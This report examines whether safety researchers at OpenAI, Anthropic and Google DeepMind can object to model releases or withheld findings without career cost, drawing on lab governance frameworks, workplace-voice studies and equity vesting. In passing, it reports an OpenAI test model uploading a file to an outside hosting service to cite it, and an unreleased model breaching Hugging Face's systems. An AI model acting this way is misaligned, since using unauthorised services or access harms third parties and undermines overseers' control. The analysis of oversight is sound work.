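# Dissent at AI labs: whether safety researchers can object to publication without career cost

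## What counts as objecting to a release, and who decides?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Each employs safety researchers, who test what a model can do and look for ways it could cause harm. Each also decides, largely on its own, how much of its work to publish. Publication means making something available outside the company: a model, a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it on one's own machines), a research paper or a safety finding. A release is the publication of a model or product.

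A researcher objects to a release when she tells someone with power over the decision that it is wrong and should change. Complaining to a colleague over lunch does not count, nor does a doubt she keeps to herself.

A researcher may object to releasing something they think should be held back, or to withholding something they think the public should know. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. An employee who had argued beforehand that Astra was not ready would have been making the first kind of objection. In October 2025, an OpenAI model under test could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and later tried to cite that file in its answer. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on September 16, 2026, according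 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. An employee who pressed for disclosure during those eleven months would have been making the second kind of objection.

Workplace researchers distinguish prohibitive voice, which is speaking up to stop something harmful, from promotive voice, which is proposing an improvement. "Do not ship this" is prohibitive. An objection to withholding a release can be phrased as either, since "stop sitting on this" and "let's publish this" are the same request.

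### Voice, exit and silence

The usual vocabulary for an unhappy employee's options comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. When an organisation gets worse, its customers and members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty, in his scheme, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. An employee who disagrees can also stay silent.

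The possibility of leaving gives a complaint some force, so a researcher whom a rival would hire tomorrow ought to get a better hearing than one with nowhere to go. But Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses the members who would have complained. OpenAI may be an example. In April 2025, *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, described a year of departures among the company's safety leaders, at least two of whom ended up at competitors. The departures suggest that senior people could leave easily and that fewer of them remained to argue, though they don't show that those who left had objected to anything and lost.

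### From a review comment to a resignation

Voice comes in degrees, and the risk changes in kind as well as in size as an objector goes further.

The way to object with the least career risk is to comment during review, for example on a draft paper or in the meeting where a team goes over test results. Reviewers are expected to find problems, and only the people who asked for the comment hear it. About the worst that can happen is that the researcher gets a reputation for slowing things down.

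A written objection, addressed to the person who will decide, leaves a record. The researcher can later prove what she warned about and when, which gives her some protection. But the recipient has to answer the memo or visibly ignore it, and it becomes evidence if the model later causes harm. That gives him a reason to resent it that he would not have with a spoken remark.

A researcher who appeals to executives or the board goes over the head of the manager who writes her performance review. The disagreement about the model then also becomes one about whether her manager handled it properly. Some companies offer anonymous channels for these appeals, but if only four people have seen a test result, anonymity probably does little to hide who objected.

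An employee's legal position changes when she takes an objection outside the company, such as to a regulator, a journalist or a third-party evaluator (an organisation such as METR that examines a company's models or safety practices). Employees owe their company confidentiality, and breaking it gives the company a ground for dismissal that is, on its face, unrelated to the objection. How much the law protects her depends on whom she told and what she told them. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to anyone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so an appeal to the board can count too, although people often use the word only for going outside.

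A researcher can also object by resigning. Objecting while employed puts her career at risk, but if she resigns she is certain to lose her salary, any shares she has not yet earned, and access to the models and unpublished results that informed her objection. Her employer can no longer give her a bad review, but it may still restrict what she says through a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which an employee promises not to criticise the company.

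Nobody has to take these steps in order. Some people resign without ever writing a memo, and someone who resigns quietly may not be objecting at all.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, is the most detailed public account of a release decision. It covers three capability areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. The aim is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

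Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee of company leaders. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for deeper testing first. If the model has reached the level OpenAI calls High, staff must also describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and the SAG judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, request more evidence or propose stronger safeguards. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too.

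All of this is advice. The chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The SAG has no veto, and OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation and that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal chaired the group, but OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework.

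OpenAI commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI does not commit to recording who disagreed. Since the chair makes any final decision for the group, an overruled member's objection could easily go unrecorded, and a researcher outside the group has even less claim to having an objection recorded.

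In the second version of the framework, OpenAI removed persuasion and left it to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. A researcher worried about political manipulation, or any harm well short of thousands of casualties, can be right and still have no grounds under the framework for raising an objection with the SAG.

Parts of this are changing. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to match new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 18 the company was rewriting that framework, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Accounts also differ on who assesses the risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report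 that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remains.

In its November post, OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to internal use to external release. OpenAI said its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the board committee's oversight. In the 2025 text, the SAG reviewed every deployment in scope, so "may" looks like a looser requirement, though the evidence is thin because it is one word in a blog post and not a formal policy.

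OpenAI accepted a list of conditions in return for permission from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important condition to be that directors of the new corporation must consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. So if a safety objection reaches the board, directors cannot, on paper, reject it on financial grounds.

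### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The company also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive responsible for carrying out the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows that version 2.2, in force from May 2025, kept the post and included a commitment to a process for staff to notify the officer anonymously of possible breaches. Under the version 2 policies, the chief executive and the officer jointly made the final decision on deployment.

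In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which estimate the danger from all its deployed models, and roadmaps with safety goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, effective July 8. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. A researcher who wants a pause now has to rely more on persuading executives than in 2023, when she could say that the company's own rule required one.

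The outside check comes from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, approve the choice of reviewers, and expect regular briefings. These powers let it find out about a problem but not stop a release. That power remains with the executives and, above them, the board. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, from the first version to May 2026, lists no duty to record a dissenting view.

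### How Google DeepMind decides

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the technical side in detail but includes very little about the people involved. A model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels can be released only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The one-paragraph section on governance does not identify who that is. It refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but does not mention recording disagreement. A reviewer on Substack, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found the section thin and the accountability to outsiders limited.

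Google (2026) states that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, complemented by an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks.) It is unclear whether the council can overturn the forum's decisions. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal group under executives Lila Ibrahim and Helen King that reviews research and projects. A researcher can work out from these descriptions which meeting matters, but would find it harder to work out whom to appeal to afterwards.

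She would also face a balancing test. Google DeepMind allows itself weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. It also counts the capabilities of rival models already on the market as a reason to consider a release less dangerous. To object successfully, she would have to show that the model would add to the harm already possible, not just that it could do harm.

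### The gap on withheld findings

Most of these procedures serve people who object to releasing a model. People who object to withholding a finding have far fewer options. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major deployments, but reserves the right to redact or summarise them. Under the disclosure framework it announced in September 2026, researchers report incidents of model misbehaviour to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express.

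A release also differs in practice from an unpublished finding because it has a date, and an objector can demand an answer before then. Without that deadline, the people in charge can keep a finding unpublished by doing nothing.

### Why a written rule is not enough

Everything described so far is a written rule about who reviews, who signs, or who may complain. A social norm is what colleagues expect of one another and reward. A company can easily have the rule without the norm, because executives can adopt a rule in an afternoon, while employees learn the norm by watching what happened to the last person who used the rule.

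Employees sometimes never learn of the rules meant for them. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that "details about safety procedures were very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had delivered. Employees who can't find out what the company committed to will find it difficult to object that colleagues are breaking that commitment.

Reporting rules also tend to cover breaches, and many objections are not about breaches. A researcher may think a release decision was wrong even though staff ran every test, the SAG met and the chief executive signed. OpenAI lets employees raise concerns about how its framework is implemented as well as violations of it, which is broader than most, but an objection that the company followed the procedure and reached a bad decision fits awkwardly even there. A researcher with that kind of objection has to rely on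 the norm.

A written rule can also push the norm in the opposite direction. OpenAI asks the SAG to recommend steps that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This is a sensible request at a company that releases products often. But everyone who prepares material for the committee also learns from it to avoid disruption, and few kinds of safety work are more disruptive than an objection shortly before a launch.

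### What an objector can lose

Career cost means any loss that follows from objecting. The most visible is dismissal, which can also mean losing equity, because shares in these companies usually vest over several years and people who leave early forfeit the rest. Other losses rarely come with formal notice, such as a worse performance review, a missed promotion, or lower standing among colleagues who now think the researcher is difficult. She may also lose access to the newest model or to the meetings where people discuss it. For a safety researcher, this may hurt more than the other losses, because without that access she cannot do her work or gather evidence for her next objection.

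Only some of the harm to a researcher's career after she objects is retaliation, meaning harm her employer imposes because she objected. It isn't retaliation if colleagues stop asking her to join their projects without a manager telling them to, or if she resigns on principle and forfeits her shares. When a manager does mean to punish her, a poor review looks much the same as an honest one, so the forms of retaliation that take less effort are also the hardest to prove.

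Other employees see what happens to a colleague who objects, but they seldom learn why. If this makes them keep quiet, it is a chilling effect, even if the employer meant no harm. A dismissal for an unrelated reason can also have this effect if the person was known for objecting.

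## Why do employees who see a danger keep quiet?

An employee who watches a colleague get into trouble for objecting learns something about the odds. Whether she then speaks up herself depends on those odds, on how much she has to lose, and on whether she expects an objection to do any good. A single condition can hold all of this. She speaks if

p × b + m > q × L

Here p is the chance that her objection changes the decision, and b is how much she values that change. The term m is what she gains from speaking up regardless of the outcome, such as a clear conscience or her colleagues' respect. On the other side, q is the chance of a penalty and L is its size.

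The value b is the most an employee would give up to get the company to delay a model. A researcher who thinks a release could kill people might put b very high, but she has to discount it for the chance that she has misread the evidence, and again if a rival is about to release something similar anyway. An employee can talk herself out of objecting with the argument about rivals, which Google DeepMind also applies to its releases.

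### What a lone objector has to believe

In an invented example, a researcher would lose $1.5 million in pay and shares (L) if the company pushed her out, and she puts the chance of that at one in ten (q = 0.1). Her expected loss is therefore $150,000. She gives her objection a one in twenty chance of success (p = 0.05) and places no value on speaking up for its own sake (m = 0). For her to object, changing the decision (b) must be worth more to her than $150,000 divided by 0.05, which is $3 million, or twice what she could lose.

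Even a little conscience greatly lowers the b at which she would object. Suppose m, the amount she would pay to be able to say later that she had tried, is $100,000. That leaves $50,000 of expected loss to cover, so she objects if b exceeds $1 million. If m is above $150,000, she objects even when she is sure to be overruled, which is probably how some people come to resign on principle.

Protecting employees from punishment can do little to make them speak up. Suppose the company becomes more tolerant, so that q falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Suppose its executives also stop taking objections seriously, so that p falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The expected loss falls to $30,000, but b must still exceed $3 million, so employees stay as quiet as before. An outsider who looked only at how the company treats objectors would have trouble seeing why.

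### Five people at once

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that five researchers sign the same objection. Each person's chance of a penalty falls to 2%, and the chance of success rises to 20% because a joint objection is harder to dismiss. The expected loss is $30,000 per person, so b need only exceed $150,000, a twentieth of what a lone objector needs. The company doesn't have to be any more lenient, since five people with a 2% risk each can together expect the same number of penalties as one person with a 10% risk.

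One reason employees don't always sign a joint letter of objection is that they can free-ride on those who do. If the decision changes, everyone who wanted the change benefits, including those who didn't sign. Suppose four people have signed and their letter has a 0.17 chance of working. A fifth signature adds 0.03 to that chance and costs the signer an expected $30,000, so signing is worth it to her only if she values the change at more than $1 million. Someone who values it at $500,000 would much prefer a letter with all five names to no letter. But she does best if the other four sign and she doesn't, and if all five think this way, nobody signs.

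People who care more have a coordination problem instead. For someone with a b of $2 million, the fifth signature is worth $60,000 and costs $30,000, so she would sign if the other four did. She wouldn't object alone, because doing so is worth $100,000 to her and carries an expected loss of $150,000. Five people like her might all sign or all stay silent, and either way none of them has a reason to change course alone. If they stay silent, it's because each is waiting for evidence that the others will sign.

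A pledge that takes effect only when the fifth person signs would help with both problems. But someone still has to draft it and approach the others, revealing her own view to each of them before she knows theirs. If the company goes after organisers, her risk stays near 0.1 however many people follow her. The invented drop to 0.02 also depends on executives seeing five worried researchers rather than a campaign against them.

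The second person to object may gain status by doing so. According to the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame, Meikle and colleagues had 1,188 people read the transcript of a sales team's meeting. A team member who publicly endorsed a colleague's contribution and credited the colleague for it raised the status of both. If that held for objections, m would be positive for the second person to speak, and she would have less reason to free-ride. But backing a colleague's idea in a sales meeting is much safer than backing her complaint about the boss's launch date.

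### What people say they withhold

The condition is useful only if employees weigh something like these terms. The most direct evidence that they do comes from asking them. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports interviews with 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students at a large urban university. They worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average.

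Of the 40 employees, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses that they thought was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The topic they most often avoided was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). Fewer avoided raising disagreements with company policies or decisions (22.5%) or concerns about ethics or fairness (20%). A man at a non-profit organisation gave an example that would be worrying in safety testing: "When there are holes in the research process, we generally don't say anything".

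Their reasons fit the condition fairly well, although they mostly feared penalties other than dismissal. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging a relationship. Twenty-five percent thought speaking up would make no difference. Fear of retaliation, meaning a lost job or promotion, came fourth at 22.5%. Twenty percent worried about harming someone else, which the condition covers only if L includes it.

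Milliken and colleagues argue that once an employee is labelled a "troublemaker", coworkers interpret everything she does through that label, so that even a request for clarification looks like an attempt to cause trouble. They trust her less and leave her out of discussions. She then finds it harder to get cooperation, her work suffers, and she becomes less likely to be promoted. Eventually a manager can give her a poor review that is accurate, and speaking up has hurt her career even though no one retaliated at any point.

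This chain of events is the researchers' own theory, which they call speculative. Their interviews can't test it because they recorded what employees feared, not what would have happened had they spoken. The sample was also small, young and drawn from four management classes. The researchers suspect that MBA students under-report their silence because they like to see themselves as people who speak up, so the study may understate how common silence is rather than overstate it.

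Fear may also lead employees to overestimate the risk, according to Milliken and colleagues, who cite earlier research showing that frightened people more readily recall information that fits their fear. If the true q is 0.1 but fear makes it feel like 0.3, the lone objector from the invented example needs a b of $9 million instead of $3 million, even if no one at the company has done anything to her.

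Employees may keep quiet because of apathy or a sense of powerlessness, as well as fear. SIOP's *The Bridge Connecting Science and Practice*, a review from the American professional society for workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is a more common cause of silence than fear. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, in which Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role. These studies don't cleanly separate powerlessness from fear, since a person who feels powerless may also feel exposed, but they are evidence that employees who keep quiet aren't always afraid.

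### Everyone knows, or nobody looks

Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something, 26 said their colleagues also knew about the issue and felt uncomfortable raising it. In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken compare this to the emperor's new clothes, with employees discussing the chief executive's nakedness behind closed doors and only the foolish or naive mentioning it in public. This is a coordination problem. A manager who hears nothing from ten people may think each has separately judged that all is well, when each is waiting for the others to speak.

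*Groupthink*, by the economist Roland Bénabou, offers a different explanation for the same silence. In its model, people avoid knowing about a problem, rather than knowing and hiding it, because thinking about the future brings them pleasure or dread and they would rather not think about a bad one. Denial spreads when it harms others. If my colleagues' refusal to face a problem makes my own prospects worse, the truth becomes more painful for me to face too, and I am more tempted to join them. When one person's denial benefits the others, it tends to limit itself.

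The right remedy depends on whether employees privately agree about a danger or are in denial about it. Employees who privately agree need a way to find out that others share their concern. That wouldn't help employees in denial, and neither would a safe reporting channel, because they would have nothing to report. The interviews favour private agreement, but they were bound to, because Milliken and colleagues asked people about concerns they had kept to themselves, and someone who has avoided forming a concern can't answer that question. At an AI company, denial could mean not running a test whose result would be unwelcome.

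### How honest bosses get yes-men

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that employees can have a reason to tell a manager what he already believes, even if he wants the truth and would not take offence at it.

The argument starts with work that nobody can measure objectively. Suppose a manager asks a researcher how likely a model is to help an amateur with some dangerous task. He can't see how carefully she works, but he can compare her answer with his own rough impression. A careful researcher's answer is usually closer to the truth than a lazy one's. Because the manager's impression is also some guide to the truth, the careful researcher's answer also tends to be closer to his, so it makes sense for him to reward agreement as a way of rewarding effort.

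This works as long as she doesn't know what he thinks. But suppose her tests point to 60%, and she gathers from his remarks in meetings that he expects about 20%. If her review depends on agreeing with him, her best answer is somewhere in between, perhaps 40%. The manager then gets a mix of his own opinion and her evidence, and he can't tell how much of each it contains.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay, and accept some loss of effort, to keep its workers honest. The urge to conform also makes the firm more likely to centralise its decisions. Ewerhart and Schmitz disputed the trade-off in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a firm with an optimally designed contract can get both effort and honesty. This important correction to the theory means that conformity comes from how a firm rewards people, not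 from subjective judgement as such. It is less reassuring in practice, because most employees work under ordinary performance reviews rather than contracts optimised for truthful reporting.

Safety research is hard to judge by results. A salesperson can point to her sales, but a researcher who warned of a danger that never materialised can't easily show whether she was wrong or the safeguards worked. Her manager has to judge her on her reasoning instead, and he tends to find it sounder when it leads to his own conclusion.

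### Standing that people earn and spend

Some people regularly contradict their boss and suffer nothing for it. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* (1958), the psychologist Edwin Hollander asked why leaders seem to uphold their group's norms more than anyone, yet have the most freedom to change them. He argued that people build up "idiosyncrasy credits" with a group by doing good work and meeting its expectations, and draw on them when they depart from those expectations. While the credits last, the group tolerates behaviour that it would punish in a newcomer.

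A researcher with plenty of credit has a lower q and L than a new one, and probably a higher p, since people who trust her work are more likely to listen. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 32.5% mentioned their own inexperience or junior position as a reason for silence. This is a problem for a safety team, because a recent arrival may see most clearly what everyone else has got used to.

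Credit also gives people a reason to wait. A researcher who expects a more dangerous model next year might keep quiet about her doubts this year to preserve her standing. When that model arrives, she has more credit but also a record of not objecting to earlier ones. And if her team values quick launches above all, she earns much of her credit by helping launches go smoothly.

Hollander's idea suggests that dissent should rise steadily with status, but Phillips (2001) recounts a series of studies that found people in the middle conform the most. People at the top feel sure of their place, and people at the bottom feel free to defy a group that doesn't much value them, while those in between want to belong and aren't certain that they do. Prato later proposed that this pattern holds only for people whose background already gives them a sense of security, and that among others the middle conforms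 least. Prato tested this on American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969. Neither version establishes where an established but not senior researcher would fall, but they make it unsafe to assume that a lab will hear more dissent simply because it promotes its safety staff a grade.

### Feeling safe, and the rules people bring with them

Amy Edmondson, a management scholar at Harvard, uses the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can ask a basic question, admit a mistake, criticise a plan or take other risks with one another without being humiliated or punished. Psychological safety is a property of the team, so the same researcher may be outspoken in one group and silent in another.

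Psychological safety lowers people's estimates of q and L but does not directly raise their estimate of p. A team can be comfortable with criticism and still keep quiet about a release if its members think the executives have made up their minds. Psychological safety within a team also may not extend to senior management. A researcher can trust the eight people she works with every day and have no idea how a vice-president she has met twice would react to the same remark.

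James Detert and Edmondson also looked at why people stay silent even under bosses who seem approachable. They attribute this silence to general beliefs about when speaking up is unsafe, which they call implicit voice theories. One is that a boss identifies with the things he has set up and will take criticism of them personally. Employees also tend to believe that they need solid data or a ready solution before speaking up, that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass him in front of others, and that speaking up will hurt their careers. People pick up these beliefs well before they meet their current manager, so his friendliness may not be enough to overturn them.

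The belief that employees need solid data or a solution before speaking up is probably the most damaging one for a safety researcher. Early evidence that a model is dangerous is often a strange result in a few test runs, and the researcher can't offer a solution because nobody yet understands the cause. If she waits for solid evidence, the model may be released before she speaks up.

### Do people who speak up pay for it?

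Researchers disagree about whether the employee expectations described above are accurate. Burris and colleagues (2022) describe one body of work in which employees who speak up get better performance ratings. In another, scholars argue that managers feel threatened by these employees, question their loyalty and rate them lower, even if their ideas would have improved results.

The clearest evidence on pay and promotion suggests that speaking up hurts both. *What Do Proactive People Do?* (Seibert, Kraimer and Crant, 2001) followed 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years. It first measured how proactive each employee was by temperament, and later measured innovation, knowledge of office politics, career initiative and voice, or speaking up at work. The first three were associated with faster salary growth and more promotions, but voice was associated with slower salary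 growth and fewer promotions, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

This is weaker proof than the two-year gap makes it seem. The researchers measured how much employees spoke up at the end of the period, and measured promotions and salary growth over the two years before that. Employees may have missed promotions because they spoke up, or they may have begun to speak up because they had missed promotions. Either would produce the same correlation.

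*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) came closer to showing cause and effect by looking at how managers respond to what people say. It compared challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, with supportive voice, which defends them. Institute for PR's *Upward Communication* summarises its three studies. In a field study of 281 restaurants, based on data from the store managers and their supervisors, those who challenged existing practice more often got poor performance ratings, and those who supported it got better ones.

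Burris had 45 MBA students, executive MBA students and working professionals play a manager and read about an employee who spoke up either to challenge existing practice or to support it. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less inclined to take up the challenger's ideas. This makes it unlikely that challengers get lower ratings only because poor performers complain more. In a second study, 51 teams of four undergraduates worked out how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department, and challengers again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions. Challenging existing practice therefore seems to make speaking up both riskier and less likely to work, and employees who call it risky and pointless may be describing a single reaction from managers.

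But there is also evidence that speaking up earns respect. Weiss and Morrison (2019), in *Speaking up and moving up*, studied how speaking up affects social status, meaning a person's prestige and esteem among others. They ran a two-wave online survey, an online experiment using a written scenario, and a laboratory experiment with teams, according to NYU Stern's *Constructive Opinions Welcomed*. In all three studies, people who spoke up had higher status than people who didn't, partly because they came across as more confident and competent. In the survey and the scenario experiment, they also seemed more helpful and concerned for others. If this held at an AI lab, m would be positive, and a researcher would gain some status among her colleagues even from an objection that failed.

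### Does it matter whether one proposes or warns?

The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that people reward suggestions (promotive voice) and punish warnings (prohibitive voice), though this would be an obvious way to reconcile these results. If it were true, it would be bad news for safety researchers, because nearly all their objections to a release are warnings.

*Does Speaking Up Help or Harm Your Career?* (Roberto, 2019) quotes Weiss and Morrison's summary, in which the people who gained status in the experiments had "raised a concern or offered an opinion that challenged the views of a superior". If prohibitive voice, meaning speech that raises concerns or objections, fully explained why speaking up harms careers, at least some of this benefit should have disappeared.

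Burris instead distinguished remarks that challenge existing practice from those that support it, so a challenging remark is not necessarily prohibitive. "Let's replace the whole testing process" is promotive because it proposes an improvement, but it also challenges existing practice. "Don't skip the test that our own policy requires" is prohibitive, but Burris would count it as supportive because it defends existing practice. MacMillan and colleagues (2020), who use the promotive and prohibitive categories, also note that the recipient can take either kind as a challenge.

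The studies' choice of judges and comparison groups seems to explain more. Burris compared challengers with people who spoke in support of the status quo. Weiss and Morrison compared people who spoke up with people who didn't. A challenger could well rank above a silent colleague and below one who supports the status quo. Burris also measured how people in charge rated performance and loyalty, while the status ratings in Weiss and Morrison's survey came from coworkers. Coworkers can admire someone for standing up to a boss who decides not to promote her.

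On that reading, the gain m comes mostly from peers, and the penalty q × L comes mostly from managers. An objector can receive both, and whether she ends up better or worse off depends on who decides her pay.

FIU Center for Leadership's *Are You Speaking Up and Being Heard?* describes a study by Burris and colleagues of 335 restaurant general managers and more than 7,000 employees, in which managers generally thought better of employees who spoke up. The exception was employees who believed they spoke up a lot but whose managers saw little of it, and they got very low evaluations. The study itself, *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, also covers employees being forced out, which is closer to what a safety researcher fears than a lower rating. The mismatch could mean that managers punish input they don't find useful. It could equally mean that managers who already think little of an employee don't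 register what she says. Under either explanation, a researcher who remembers giving four warnings would be in trouble if her manager didn't remember any.

A good relationship with the manager doesn't solve the problem either. Charlice Hurst, who worked on research reported by the Mendoza School of Business, says that employees with strong relationships to their leaders didn't raise challenging messages more readily and that the leaders weren't more receptive, though the team had expected both. Employees may also fear losing a friendly relationship. One research engineer told Milliken and colleagues that he didn't want to risk offending a partner at his firm who gave him access to a lot of information.

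### What carries over to a research lab

The measured results come from restaurant staff, MBA students and undergraduates, who differ a lot from people who test AI models. The mechanisms that depend on how an organisation works should carry over better. Prendergast's argument requires only subjective reviews, which labs have. A few people at a lab also control access to models, computing power and meetings, so being labelled "difficult" could do an employee as much harm there as in a bank.

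The gains in status are harder to count on. In a scenario experiment, the person judging the objector loses nothing if the objector wins. At an AI company, colleagues may have spent a year on the model an objector wants to delay, and many own shares whose value depends on it. They are more like the threatened managers in Burris's studies than like neutral onlookers. Researchers outside the company might admire her for objecting, but they won't find out unless she tells them, which could break her confidentiality agreement.

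Safety researchers have it easier in one respect than the people in these studies, because finding problems is their job. Management scholars usually treat speaking up as something beyond an employee's duties. If a safety researcher reviews a test report and misses a serious flaw, that counts against her too, so staying quiet can also hurt her career, which the simple condition leaves out. This probably protects her best during formal review. Once the review is over and the company has decided, no assigned task requires her to keep objecting, and colleagues who thought her diligent during the review may start to find her obstructive.

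The stakes also differ, since nobody in the bookstore exercise believed that a bad supply plan might kill people. A researcher who believes this about a model may have a b far above any figure in the invented example, and she would then object at odds that would keep a restaurant manager quiet. But a grave danger doesn't by itself lead to loud objections. If the harm is also very uncertain, or if she thinks another company will cause it anyway, b is much smaller even before she multiplies it by p.

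She also has little evidence for estimating q. Many objections at a lab happen in private and end without incident, so she knows only about the few cases in which someone left or the company dismissed them. If one new dismissal raises her estimate from 2% to 6%, the b she needs to speak triples, and the same happens for every colleague who heard the news.

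## How do pay, promotion and standing at AI labs affect dissent?

No AI lab appears to have published promotion or retention figures for staff who objected to a decision. Outsiders have to infer how dissent affects careers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind from the incentives employees face there and from interviews with employees. Most of those interviews took place before 2025, and most participants worked at ordinary technology companies rather than at the labs that build the most capable models.

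Pay mainly affects how much an objector could lose. Promotion and standing also affect the chance that her objection works, because the person she has to persuade has a career to consider too.

### Unvested shares

Lab researchers often receive much of their pay as shares that vest (become theirs to keep) in instalments, commonly over four years. Many companies also impose a cliff, a minimum period before any shares vest, traditionally twelve months. Under a twelve-month cliff, an employee who loses her job in the eleventh month leaves with no shares.

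In April 2025, OpenAI shortened its vesting cliff, the time new hires must work before receiving any equity, to six months. That December it told staff it was ending the cliff, according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks. New hires had feared "being let go before accessing their first chunk of equity", according to the Journal, as quoted in Nusca's *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025). Simo probably had ambitious projects in mind rather than objections, but a new hire dismissed before the cliff would lose the same equity in either case.

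Removing the six-month cliff helps only a little. Suppose a researcher has a grant of $2.4 million that vests at $50,000 a month, and she loses her job at the end of her fifth month. With the cliff, she loses the whole $2.4 million. Without it, she keeps $250,000 and loses $2.15 million. At the odds used for the lone objector earlier (a one in ten chance of the penalty and a one in twenty chance of success), the value she must place on changing the decision for objecting to be worthwhile falls from $4.8 million to $4.3 million. A colleague in her third year gains nothing, because she has already passed the cliff.

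A vesting cliff does give people a reason to delay objecting, and that effect is worth removing. Under a twelve-month cliff, the same researcher in her eleventh month could secure $600,000 by staying quiet for a few more weeks, and the model might be released by then.

The share price matters more than the vesting cliff. If the company's value triples after the grant, the $2.15 million the researcher has yet to earn becomes $6.45 million, and her threshold for objecting also triples. Dissent therefore costs researchers more as a lab succeeds, which may also be when its models are most dangerous.

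### Savings and share sales

Vested shares make dissent easier if the company can't take them back. Whether it can depends on the contract. But an employee of a private company has to wait for it to arrange a sale or go public before she can sell her shares. Until then, she may still depend on her salary even if her shares are worth a lot.

Financial security seems to matter a good deal to whether people act on ethical concerns at work. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers in 2022 about such concerns and interviewed 21 of them. Those who had found it easier to act mentioned savings, low debts or having nobody else to support. One no longer needed his pay because he had received life insurance money after his father died. Those who had found it harder mentioned their families, high prices and, in one case, "Money."

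A share sale therefore probably raises the financial risk of dissent before it happens and lowers it afterwards. The company usually decides when a sale happens and who may take part, so an employee waiting for one has a reason to stay on good terms with the company until the sale closes.

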